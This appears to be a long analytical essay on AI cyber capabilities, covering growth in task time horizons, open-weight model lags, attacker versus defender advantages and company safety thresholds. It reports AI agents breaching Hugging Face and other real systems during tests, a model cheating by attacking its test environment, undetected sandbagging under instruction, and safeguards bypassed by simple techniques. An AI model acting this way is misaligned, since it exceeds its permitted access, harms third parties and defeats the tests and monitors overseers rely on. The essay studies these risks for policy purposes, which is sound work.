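Epoch AI's index has gaps too. Only one of its benchmarks is explicitly about defence, and most of the others measure exploit building. The index also omits one of Mythos Preview's most striking results, its three completed attacks on AISI's "Cooling Tower" range. This is because Epoch AI scored the ranges by the average number of steps completed, and AISI had published no average for Cooling Tower.

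### How quickly cyber time horizons are growing

AISI also measures progress on self-contained cybersecurity tasks by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. A task's length is an estimate of how long an expert would need to do it. AISI timed real people on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' judgement for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

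In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The first estimate implies almost threefold growth in a year and the second almost sixfold. Over two years, they imply 8-fold and about 34-fold growth. The new estimate didn't depend on any single model, since leaving out one at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

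Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the faster trend too. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours should take almost two years. Mythos Preview came out just over six months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time at these tasks, and six tasks is a very small sample, so this comparison isn't enough to estimate a new doubling time. AISI couldn't say whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

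It also couldn't measure how far ahead they were. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so a model that can reliably do 12-hour tasks and one that can do 100-hour tasks would both pass every task. AISI also had few human timings for the longest tasks, and different experts could have been much faster or slower.

Software engineering showed similar growth over the same period. AISI used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. One extra model can't change a long series by much, so the small difference isn't strong evidence that Mythos Preview was ordinary at software engineering.

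### Small test budgets can hide a jump

AISI's time horizons come from tests that limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task. The limit makes models from different years comparable, but it also makes the newer ones look weaker than they are. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and without the limit it always completed the sixth as well. Success rates without the limit were so high that AISI could no longer calculate a horizon.

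AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, compares models released before November 2025 with those released that month. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. Both gave the models a way to compress the record of their earlier work so they wouldn't run out of space. Older models gained something from the larger budgets and then levelled off. Newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

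A low token limit can make two models look much closer than they are. If both fail most tasks within 2 million tokens, a tester with that limit will report a small gap. With 50 million, the older model might hardly improve while the newer one solves many more tasks. AISI's fixed limit probably also understates the growth in time horizons, because it holds back the newest models most.

A tester can also create a false jump by giving only the new model a larger budget. AISI avoided this in its harder set of hacking challenges by giving every model five attempts with up to 50 million tokens each. It still found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

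In the joint study, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the same model would need about 2.4 billion tokens to reach 60%.

A single attempt would still be fairly cheap. AISI's attempts, limited to 50 million tokens each, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the rate of the most expensive one, 2.4 billion tokens would cost under $3,000. But ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost a tester close to $3 million, while an attacker may need only one success. Testers are therefore more likely than a determined attacker to stop too early.

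AISI and Irregular can't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the software around them. They also studied only cybersecurity. AISI cites METR results suggesting that larger budgets may not keep helping on every kind of software engineering task.

Irregular proposes comparing models by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If the budget for each attempt is too small, almost none succeed and the cost per success is very high. This cost falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to attempts the model has already ruined. Two models may reach their lowest cost at very different budgets, so a test with one fixed budget can favour either model.

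## How long does a lead last, and when is that long enough?

A lead is decisive only if its holder can use it before rivals catch up and before defenders respond. The holder's time to spare is:

$$\min(\text{catch-up time},\ \text{response time}) - \text{time needed to use the lead}$$

Suppose an attacker needs seven days to build an exploit and carry out the attack, and its rivals are five months behind. If the target installs a fix after two days, the lead doesn't help because the attack comes too late. If the target takes ten days, the attacker has three days to spare, and a longer lead would add nothing. If the target takes two years, the attacker has almost five months in which no rival can do the same.

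Some advantages last longer than the lead that won them. A patent usually runs for 20 years, so the first company to design a new antibody needs to stay ahead only until it files for one.

### Gaps that close and gaps that last

Fogelson and colleagues ask whether a developer with a fixed budget can ever catch up with one that keeps spending more. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The paper estimates that effective training compute grows almost fourfold a year for the developer with the fixed budget and more than elevenfold for the other, so the ratio between them triples every year.

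Whether the gap in results closes depends on the measure. A bounded measure has a maximum, such as a success rate of 100%. Both developers approach the maximum, so the gap eventually shrinks to almost nothing, however unequal their budgets are. If a measure P has no maximum and grows steadily with compute C, the gap closes only if

$$\lim_{C \to \infty} \frac{P(C)}{\log \log C} = 0$$

Few measures meet this condition, because the logarithm of a logarithm hardly grows. A hundredfold increase in compute, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, raises log log C by about 2%. Time horizons grow far faster than log log C, so the gap in time horizons never closes.

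The paper shows both outcomes with a single trend. It starts the two developers level in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and assumes that the richer one's 50% time horizon doubles every seven months. The poorer one follows the same path at about 55% of the speed. The paper's settings give these results:

| Years since the start | Time horizon, richer | Time horizon, poorer | Success on four-hour tasks, richer | Success on four-hour tasks, poorer |
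|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 hour | 22 minutes | 24% | 11% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 71% | 28% |
| 6 | 120 hours | 5 hours | 95% | 55% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99% | 79% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |

On four-hour tasks, the gap peaks at about 47 percentage points just before year five and drops to 8 by year ten. Meanwhile, the richer developer's time horizon grows from almost three times the poorer one's in year two to more than 200 times in year ten. Fogelson and colleagues describe these figures as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

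By year ten, the cheaper model would therefore do for four-hour jobs but not for a project of several working years.

Dangerous abilities can be of either kind. Once a model can reliably break into a system that never changes, a better model adds little, and poorer developers' models will eventually be able to do the same. But Fogelson and colleagues note that how many targets a model can attack, how fast it can exploit them and how well it can adapt to active defenders may have no upper limit, or may depend on who is ahead.

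They add two caveats that matter for the next few years. In a winner-takes-all contest, such as bidding for a government contract, the better model can keep winning even when the two are almost equal. A gap that closes in the long run can also widen for years first, as the table shows. The theory assumes that both developers benefit equally from better algorithms, so if the leaders keep their methods secret, the others will catch up more slowly.

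### How far behind are open-weight models?

By December 2026 the poorer developer in that example would be about 20 months behind. Real open-weight models are much closer than that, probably because their developers have also increased their spending and learned from the leaders.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations of this kind than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from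 the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

On general tests, the lag is often shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

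These lags grow daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average general lag at about four months and notes that the gap "resets every release cycle".

A short general lag can hide a large gap in one domain. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in the summer. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on ExploitBench. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it built a full exploit for none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20.

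The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation for the gap. A US government adviser had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so such training would pass on general skills but few hacking skills. The accusation may be true, but the 95 days alone could also explain the gap. Kimi K3 was roughly level with April's public closed models, one of which, GPT-5.5, built at most one full exploit in the benchmark's original tests.

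Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to reliability and efficiency over long tasks than to basic knowledge of cybersecurity. An attacker can partly make up for low reliability by making more attempts. At a success rate of 10%, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success, provided nobody notices the failures.

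Extra attempts can also be cheap. AISI found that, at list prices, a long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. For $1,000, an attacker could make 11 attempts with Opus 4.6 or about 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network, so extra attempts might not be enough.

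Later open-weight models could build full exploits. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched a June closed model on three new ranges.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it measures | Lag |
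|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | several | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three cyber ranges | about 5 months, from June to the release of the weights |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
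| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 177 days |

The lag in cybersecurity shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but there is no clear sign that it has kept shrinking. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July, while downloadable models have become more capable. The leading models have improved too. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor the June model completed AISI's hardest range, whereas AISI found that both of OpenAI's Astra models could solve "Zero Energy".

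All these estimates measure the lead from a closed model's release, so a company that uses a model internally for two months before releasing it has a lead two months longer than estimated.

### Can defenders use the head start?

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. Project Glasswing and Daybreak try to use that time by giving defenders early access.

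Project Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building complete exploits. In their tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

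Four months is a short time for this much work. Someone has to confirm each flaw and write, test and distribute a fix, and then users have to install it. If maintainers could fix a total of 60 flaws a day, 10,000 would take about five and a half months, not counting the time users take to install the fixes.

Publishing a fix also creates a risk, because it tells attackers that older versions have a flaw. Defenders used to have weeks to install the fix before an attack. For example, the WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tests how much AI shortens that time. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that many users have not yet fixed.

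Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recently fixed flaws in one part of Firefox. The first took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. It also got full control of Windows through 8 of 21 recently fixed flaws, at an average of about $2,000 each. The next-best model, Opus 4.8, exploited two of the Firefox flaws and none of the Windows ones, so the stronger model's lead again appeared mainly at the last step.

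| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| WannaCry, from fix to attack (2017) | 59 days |
| Citrix Bleed, a flaw in network equipment, from fix to public exploit (2023) | about 2 weeks |
| Mythos Preview, first Firefox exploit | under 1 hour |
| Firefox, from published fix to release (median for the flaws tested) | 19 days |
| Windows Autopatch, until 90% of a company's devices get the update | 7 days |
| Windows Autopatch, until a forced restart | 11 days |

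Xiao and colleagues note that attackers still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But if these steps took three days, an attacker with such a model could still strike before most companies had finished updating.

By October an open-weight model could do similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, much of it on preparation, and a similar amount on Google Chrome without success.

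Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. A fix that becomes public on a random day waits an average of three and a half days for the next release, still longer than GLM-5.3's fastest attempt took. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to release, which would remove the wait.

Much other equipment can't be updated even once a month. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems and medical devices, which often have fixed maintenance windows or depend on the manufacturer for updates. If a hospital can update a scanner only once a year, a head start of four to seven months will often run out before the next update.

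### What attackers have done so far

Defenders moved first. On September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, when the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

Two months later that had begun to change. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software that lets AI agents run much of an attack, often with cheap open-weight models or closed models accessed through illegal resellers. One such program was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

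The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. AI agents were faster, more thorough and cheaper than human attackers without these tools. Within minutes, they can find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

So far, whether attackers use AI at all seems to matter much more than whether they have the best model or the second best. An attacker who can get in with a stolen password has no reason to pay for a model that builds browser exploits. Even the most capable models often use simple methods. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

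The rise began soon after the release of GLM-5.3, so the spread of open-weight models could explain it. But the NCSC also said that the tools these agents use offer only what a typical attacker could already get, so better software, lower prices or imitation could explain the rise just as well.

The known attacks may also not be representative of all attacks. The NCSC describes the current tools as noisy, meaning easy to detect. A government with a much stronger model might use it rarely and quietly, and its victims might not find out for years. The evidence that most detected attacks don't depend on the latest models therefore doesn't rule out that someone has used a frontier model's advantage against a well-protected target.

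That advantage could matter more if organisations fix the easy weaknesses, because attackers would then face harder targets, where the gap between models is widest. In early December the NCSC published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argues that, for now, attackers gain more than defenders. As Martin explains, an attacker gets a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or doesn't. Automated systems learn and act well with such a signal, but a defender often has none. If nothing happens after a change to the network, the change may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack to stop.

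Mistakes also hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose exploit fails can usually try again. A defender works on live systems, where a bad fix can shut down the business as thoroughly as an attack would. Somebody therefore has to approve each risky change, which limits how fast the defence can move. If an AI agent can write a fix in ten minutes but the company takes five days to approve it, making the agent ten times as fast would save only nine minutes.

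The case for defenders depends on the longer term. When a software maker fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against anyone who installs the update. Xiao and colleagues also recommend rewriting important programs in safer programming languages and adding protections that block whole types of exploit. These measures don't require anyone to find each flaw.

Fixing most flaws can be especially effective when an attack needs several in a row. Suppose an attack has three stages and ten flaws would work at each, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. If defenders fix nine of the ten flaws at each stage, only one combination is left. In a small real example, all of Ament and colleagues' attacks on the most recent Firefox versions relied on the same additional, unpublished flaw, so Mozilla's fix for it should make similar attacks harder.

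But new code brings new flaws, and a stronger model may find flaws that its predecessor missed. Defenders would have to repeat the work with each new generation of models, and they benefit from going first only if they finish before attackers get a comparable model.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish companies that write software from organisations that run it. A software maker can search its own code, test a fix automatically and send it to millions of users, so AI helps it a great deal. A hospital or factory has to install other people's fixes on systems it can't easily switch off. Attackers will probably have the advantage over organisations like these for the next few years, even if the newest browsers and operating systems become safer.

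Fogelson and colleagues add that attack and defence may depend on different skills. One model might be slightly better at finding flaws, while another is better at writing fixes or detecting intruders. The spread of open-weight models will make both kinds of skill more common, but that does not determine whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

### Could a lead give one country an advantage?

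The consulting firm Booz Allen, a major contractor to the US military and intelligence agencies, argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that the United States needs "cyber overmatch", a clear and lasting superiority in cyber operations. It says a leading model can now carry out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. It recommends faster automated defence, binding deadlines for protecting critical infrastructure and constant testing of foreign models. The firm would profit from much of this work, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

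A lead of a few months could plausibly matter between states if the leading country uses that time to gain something that outlasts the lead. It might get into another country's networks and stay there after the other side has an equally good model. It might also repair its own systems before the other side catches up.

Some governments try to make such leads last by restricting rivals' access to advanced chips. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that this can preserve a gap indefinitely where more capability is always valuable. If a rival becomes dangerous once it reaches a fixed level of capability, the controls only delay it. That delay can still be useful. If replacing the vulnerable equipment in a power grid takes three years, a two-year delay covers most of that time, while a five-month delay covers about a seventh of it.

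Deployment time is the first obstacle to turning a lead into power. A military has to choose targets, gather information about them, test the operation and get political approval. If that takes four months and the lead lasts five, the military has only one month to use it. Booz Allen also stresses that a model's danger depends on the tools and software around it and on how independently it can act. A country with the second-best model and an experienced cyber force may therefore be more dangerous than one with the best model and no such force.

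British officials' view of their adversaries supports this. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that China "is best positioned" to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure. Yet China's best publicly available models trail the American ones. Horne is concerned about China's intent and experience as well as its AI. China has repeatedly denied similar accusations.

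Secrecy makes a lead hard to measure and exploit. A government can compare public models, but Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The near-simultaneous refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis show how wrong a company could be about its lead. A country that believed it was six months ahead might attack and then find that its rival had kept an equally good model secret.

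Using a secret exploit also risks revealing it. A victim that discovers the attack can fix the flaw and warn others, so each use may leave fewer vulnerable targets for the next. Keeping the exploit secret avoids that problem, but an ability can't deter or pressure a rival that doesn't know about it.

Retaliation limits what even a successful attack can achieve. Suppose a country could disable 95% of a rival's 200 nuclear missiles through their computer systems. Ten would remain, enough to destroy several cities, and the attacker couldn't be sure in advance that the number would be that low. The rival could also respond with conventional weapons, sanctions or cyberattacks, and a country that leads in AI is likely to depend heavily on its own networks. A small lead in models is therefore much more likely to help a country with spying, sabotage or bargaining than to give it the dominance that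 Bostrom described.

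## When should models be tested, and how much room should be left before a threshold?

Defenders can use a head start only if somebody notices a dangerous ability early. AI companies try to catch such abilities early with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their policies call for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 companies, most of which set such thresholds and compare them with test results.

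A test measures only what a model can do at the time, and the next model may be much better. If a company waits for a test to put a model above the threshold, it may find out months late. It can instead set a lower warning level and start preparing once a model reaches it. The gap between the warning level and the threshold is the safety buffer, which has to be large enough for the company to finish preparing before a model reaches the threshold.

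### How wide should the buffer be?

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once its time horizon for cyberattacks reaches 40 hours. If time horizons double every d months and the company tests every t months, it should set the warning level no higher than:

$$\text{warning level} = \frac{\text{threshold}}{2^{\,t/d}}$$

The denominator is how much ability can grow between two tests. AISI's two estimates of the doubling time, eight months and later 4.7, give very different results:

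| Time between tests | Growth if ability doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |

With tests six months apart, the warning level is about 24 hours under the slower estimate and 16.5 under the faster one. Suppose the company relies on the slower estimate, but ability is doubling every 4.7 months. It could test a model with a 23-hour time horizon and see no reason to act. By the next test, the time horizon would be 56 hours, and models would have been past the threshold for more than two months.

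This calculation gives only the minimum buffer. The company also needs time to prepare safeguards, its tests may understate what a model can do, and the next model may be well ahead of the trend. With a 4.7-month doubling time, the warning level drops with each allowance:

| Allowance | Divide by | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Six months between tests | 2.4 | 16.5 hours |
| Two months to prepare safeguards | 1.3 | 12.3 hours |
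| Tests that show half the model's true ability | 2 | 6.1 hours |
| A model seven months ahead of the trend | 2.8 | 2.2 hours |

The last two allowances are only illustrations, though the seven months matches Epoch AI's estimate of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. With all four allowances, the warning level is 2.2 hours, about one eighteenth of the 40-hour threshold. If nothing went wrong, models would take about 20 months to get from that level to the threshold, so a buffer large enough to cover bad luck will usually give the warning far too early.

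### Why partial progress gives an earlier warning

Testers can get an earlier warning if they measure how far a model gets instead of counting only complete successes. Suppose four successive models each make ten attempts at a 32-step attack, and the first error ends an attempt.

| Step accuracy | Average steps completed | Chance of at least one full success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.8% |
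| 85% | 6 | 5% |
| 90% | 9 | 29% |
| 95% | 15 | 88% |

Testers who count only full successes would probably record zero for each of the first three models and several for the fourth, while those who count steps would see the average more than double before the first likely success.

A scale of partial progress can still have gaps. Carlini and colleagues used a five-level scale for crashes, on which Opus 4.6 almost never got past level 2. Mythos Preview sometimes reached level 5 (complete control) but rarely stopped at levels 3 or 4. Models seem to pass through the middle levels so quickly that those levels give hardly any warning. A scale with more levels between a minor crash and complete control might give more.

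The right size for the buffer also depends on the measure. Suppose a company had set its threshold at exploiting 10% of the flaws in ExploitGym and, using the 2.4-fold buffer, its warning level at about 4%. Opus 4.6 exploited 1.7% of them, so it would not have reached the warning level. Mythos Preview, announced two months later, exploited 17%, passing the threshold. A 2.4-fold buffer is reasonable for time horizons, which have grown fairly steadily, but far too small for a success rate that can rise tenfold from one model to the next.

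### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google require

The three companies' policies differ in when they call for an assessment and in how they treat a model that only employees can use.

| Policy | When the company assesses models | Internal use and training | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses in between for much more capable models | Public analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses much greater risks | No stated buffer since 2024 |
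| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | During development and before release | Safeguards during development if a model reaches "Critical" | A lower level, "High", comes before "Critical" |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again after a substantial change | Review before high-risk internal use, for some kinds of risk | Yes, but without a stated size |

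Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in the scale of training. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that effective training compute grows more than elevenfold a year for a developer that keeps raising its spending, so a sixfold margin would now last about nine months. Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024 because it couldn't confidently predict how large a buffer it needed, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

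At the same time, Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic had reviewed its first year under the policy and found that one set of tests had finished three days late. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

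A longer interval between tests can be safer if it leads to better tests. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six. If hurried tests reveal only half of a model's ability, a company that tests every three months needs a 3.1-fold buffer, while one that tests accurately every six months needs only a 2.4-fold buffer.

In 2024 Anthropic saw little risk in having no precise buffer, because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It added that it might need numerical predictions later. Mythos Preview's jump in the ability to build exploits suggests that Anthropic now needs them, at least in cybersecurity.

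Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It argued that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow.

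Anthropic's threshold for automated research is hard to detect in time. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as reached if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, three months at double the usual pace would add about 7 points instead of 3.5. That difference is about as large as the uncertainty in a single score, so the company might need six months or more to be sure the pace had doubled. Anthropic says earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

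Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, includes a safety buffer. Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It may test more often if progress makes the buffer too small. After each later round of training, it checks whether the model has changed enough to need another full assessment.

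Google may also change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company concludes that the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable after a false alarm. But if Google raises the threshold each time, the buffer shrinks as models approach the critical level.

In April 2026 Google added "Tracked Capability Levels" to its safety framework, at which a model could cause significant but not severe harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI team member, distinguishes these from alert thresholds. Reaching an alert threshold means that a model may be close to a critical level, while a tracked level is a lesser danger that needs its own safeguards. One tracked level covers models that might evade human oversight, but the analysis finds it unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

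OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, while a model at Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The original framework also had Low and Medium levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, argues that these helped people judge how dangerous a model was, even if they had little practical effect. High can serve as a warning level for Critical, but the label doesn't show whether a model has just reached High or is close to Critical.

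### Mythos Preview: a warning before release

None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cyberattacks, so the company had to rely on its own judgement when it restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. Only a month earlier, it had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues then spent about a month testing Mythos Preview. The model did so well on most existing benchmarks that they turned to testing it on unknown flaws in real software.

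Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a working exploit by morning. Software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Anthropic gave access to selected defenders first. If it had released the model to everyone, attackers could have looked for the same flaws while most were still unfixed.

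Anthropic discovered the danger before a general release, but only once it had a model that could already do the damage. Opus 4.6 had almost no success at building exploits in Anthropic's tests, so those tests gave little indication of what the next model, Mythos Preview, would do. Testing every six months could have missed the jump, because the two models were only two months apart. Even the April tests didn't show the full extent of the problem, since AISI later got better results from a newer version of Mythos Preview.

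### Astra: a delay during development

Under OpenAI's formal threshold, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on such systems when given only a general goal.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| February | Released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity |
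| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned run |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run under new security rules |
| September 1 | Announced that Astra was Critical |
| September 3 | Released Astra with limits on its cybersecurity abilities |

Another reason for the pause, besides Astra, was that agents running a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while attempting the ExploitGym tests. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests. Testing for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous, so a company needs some safeguards in place before it starts.

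On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter security requirements for Astra and a pause in any internal work that didn't meet them. OpenAI acted while it was still unsure whether Astra was Critical, 25 days before it confirmed this. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have lost most of the time it used to strengthen its safeguards.

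The warning still came late for development. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for a Critical model, but some of its work with Astra had gone ahead without the security it now required. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools only after August 7. On August 18, many projects were still waiting for secure systems to run on. OpenAI had known since February that its models were at High, but six months later it had not finished preparing for Critical.

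OpenAI had made Astra harder to misuse by the time it was released. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in one test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult exploit tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

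OpenAI also found that when testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitoring system detecting it (*Safety overview*, 2026). Because Astra was following instructions, the result doesn't show that it hides its abilities on its own. But if a model underperformed this way in a future test, it could score below the warning level, and the buffer would be useless.

### Testing before internal use

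Tests before release protect the public, but employees may already have used the model for weeks or months. During that time, the model could be stolen, act against instructions, or help build its successor. OpenAI now blocks internal use of models like Astra until they pass an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended.

Google requires a review before high-risk internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research or evade oversight. For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, it reviews only external releases, because it considers background checks and access controls enough to deal with malicious employees. The Hugging Face incident involved no malicious employee, which is a reason to doubt that these measures are enough. A model capable of cyberattacks may therefore need a review before internal use even if it has no other dangerous abilities.

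Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic recently added a 14-day delay before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The company also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's parameters.

Two weeks should be long enough for most tests. A typical attempt by GPT-6 Astra at AISI's "Zero Energy" range took less than two days, and testers can run several attempts at once. Two weeks may not be long enough to fix the problems testers find, since OpenAI took almost four weeks to get from its first warning about Astra to a release.

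The US government may also see top models up to 30 days before release, under a voluntary framework that a June 2026 executive order called for. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis by Lawfare, the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government has acted more forcefully in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

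Thirty days would give government testers about as long as OpenAI had between its first warning about Astra and the release. But "up to" 30 days sets no minimum. The 30 days also depend on the release date, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for months before the government saw it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement, so outsiders can't judge how well it works.

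### A proposal to limit AI in steps

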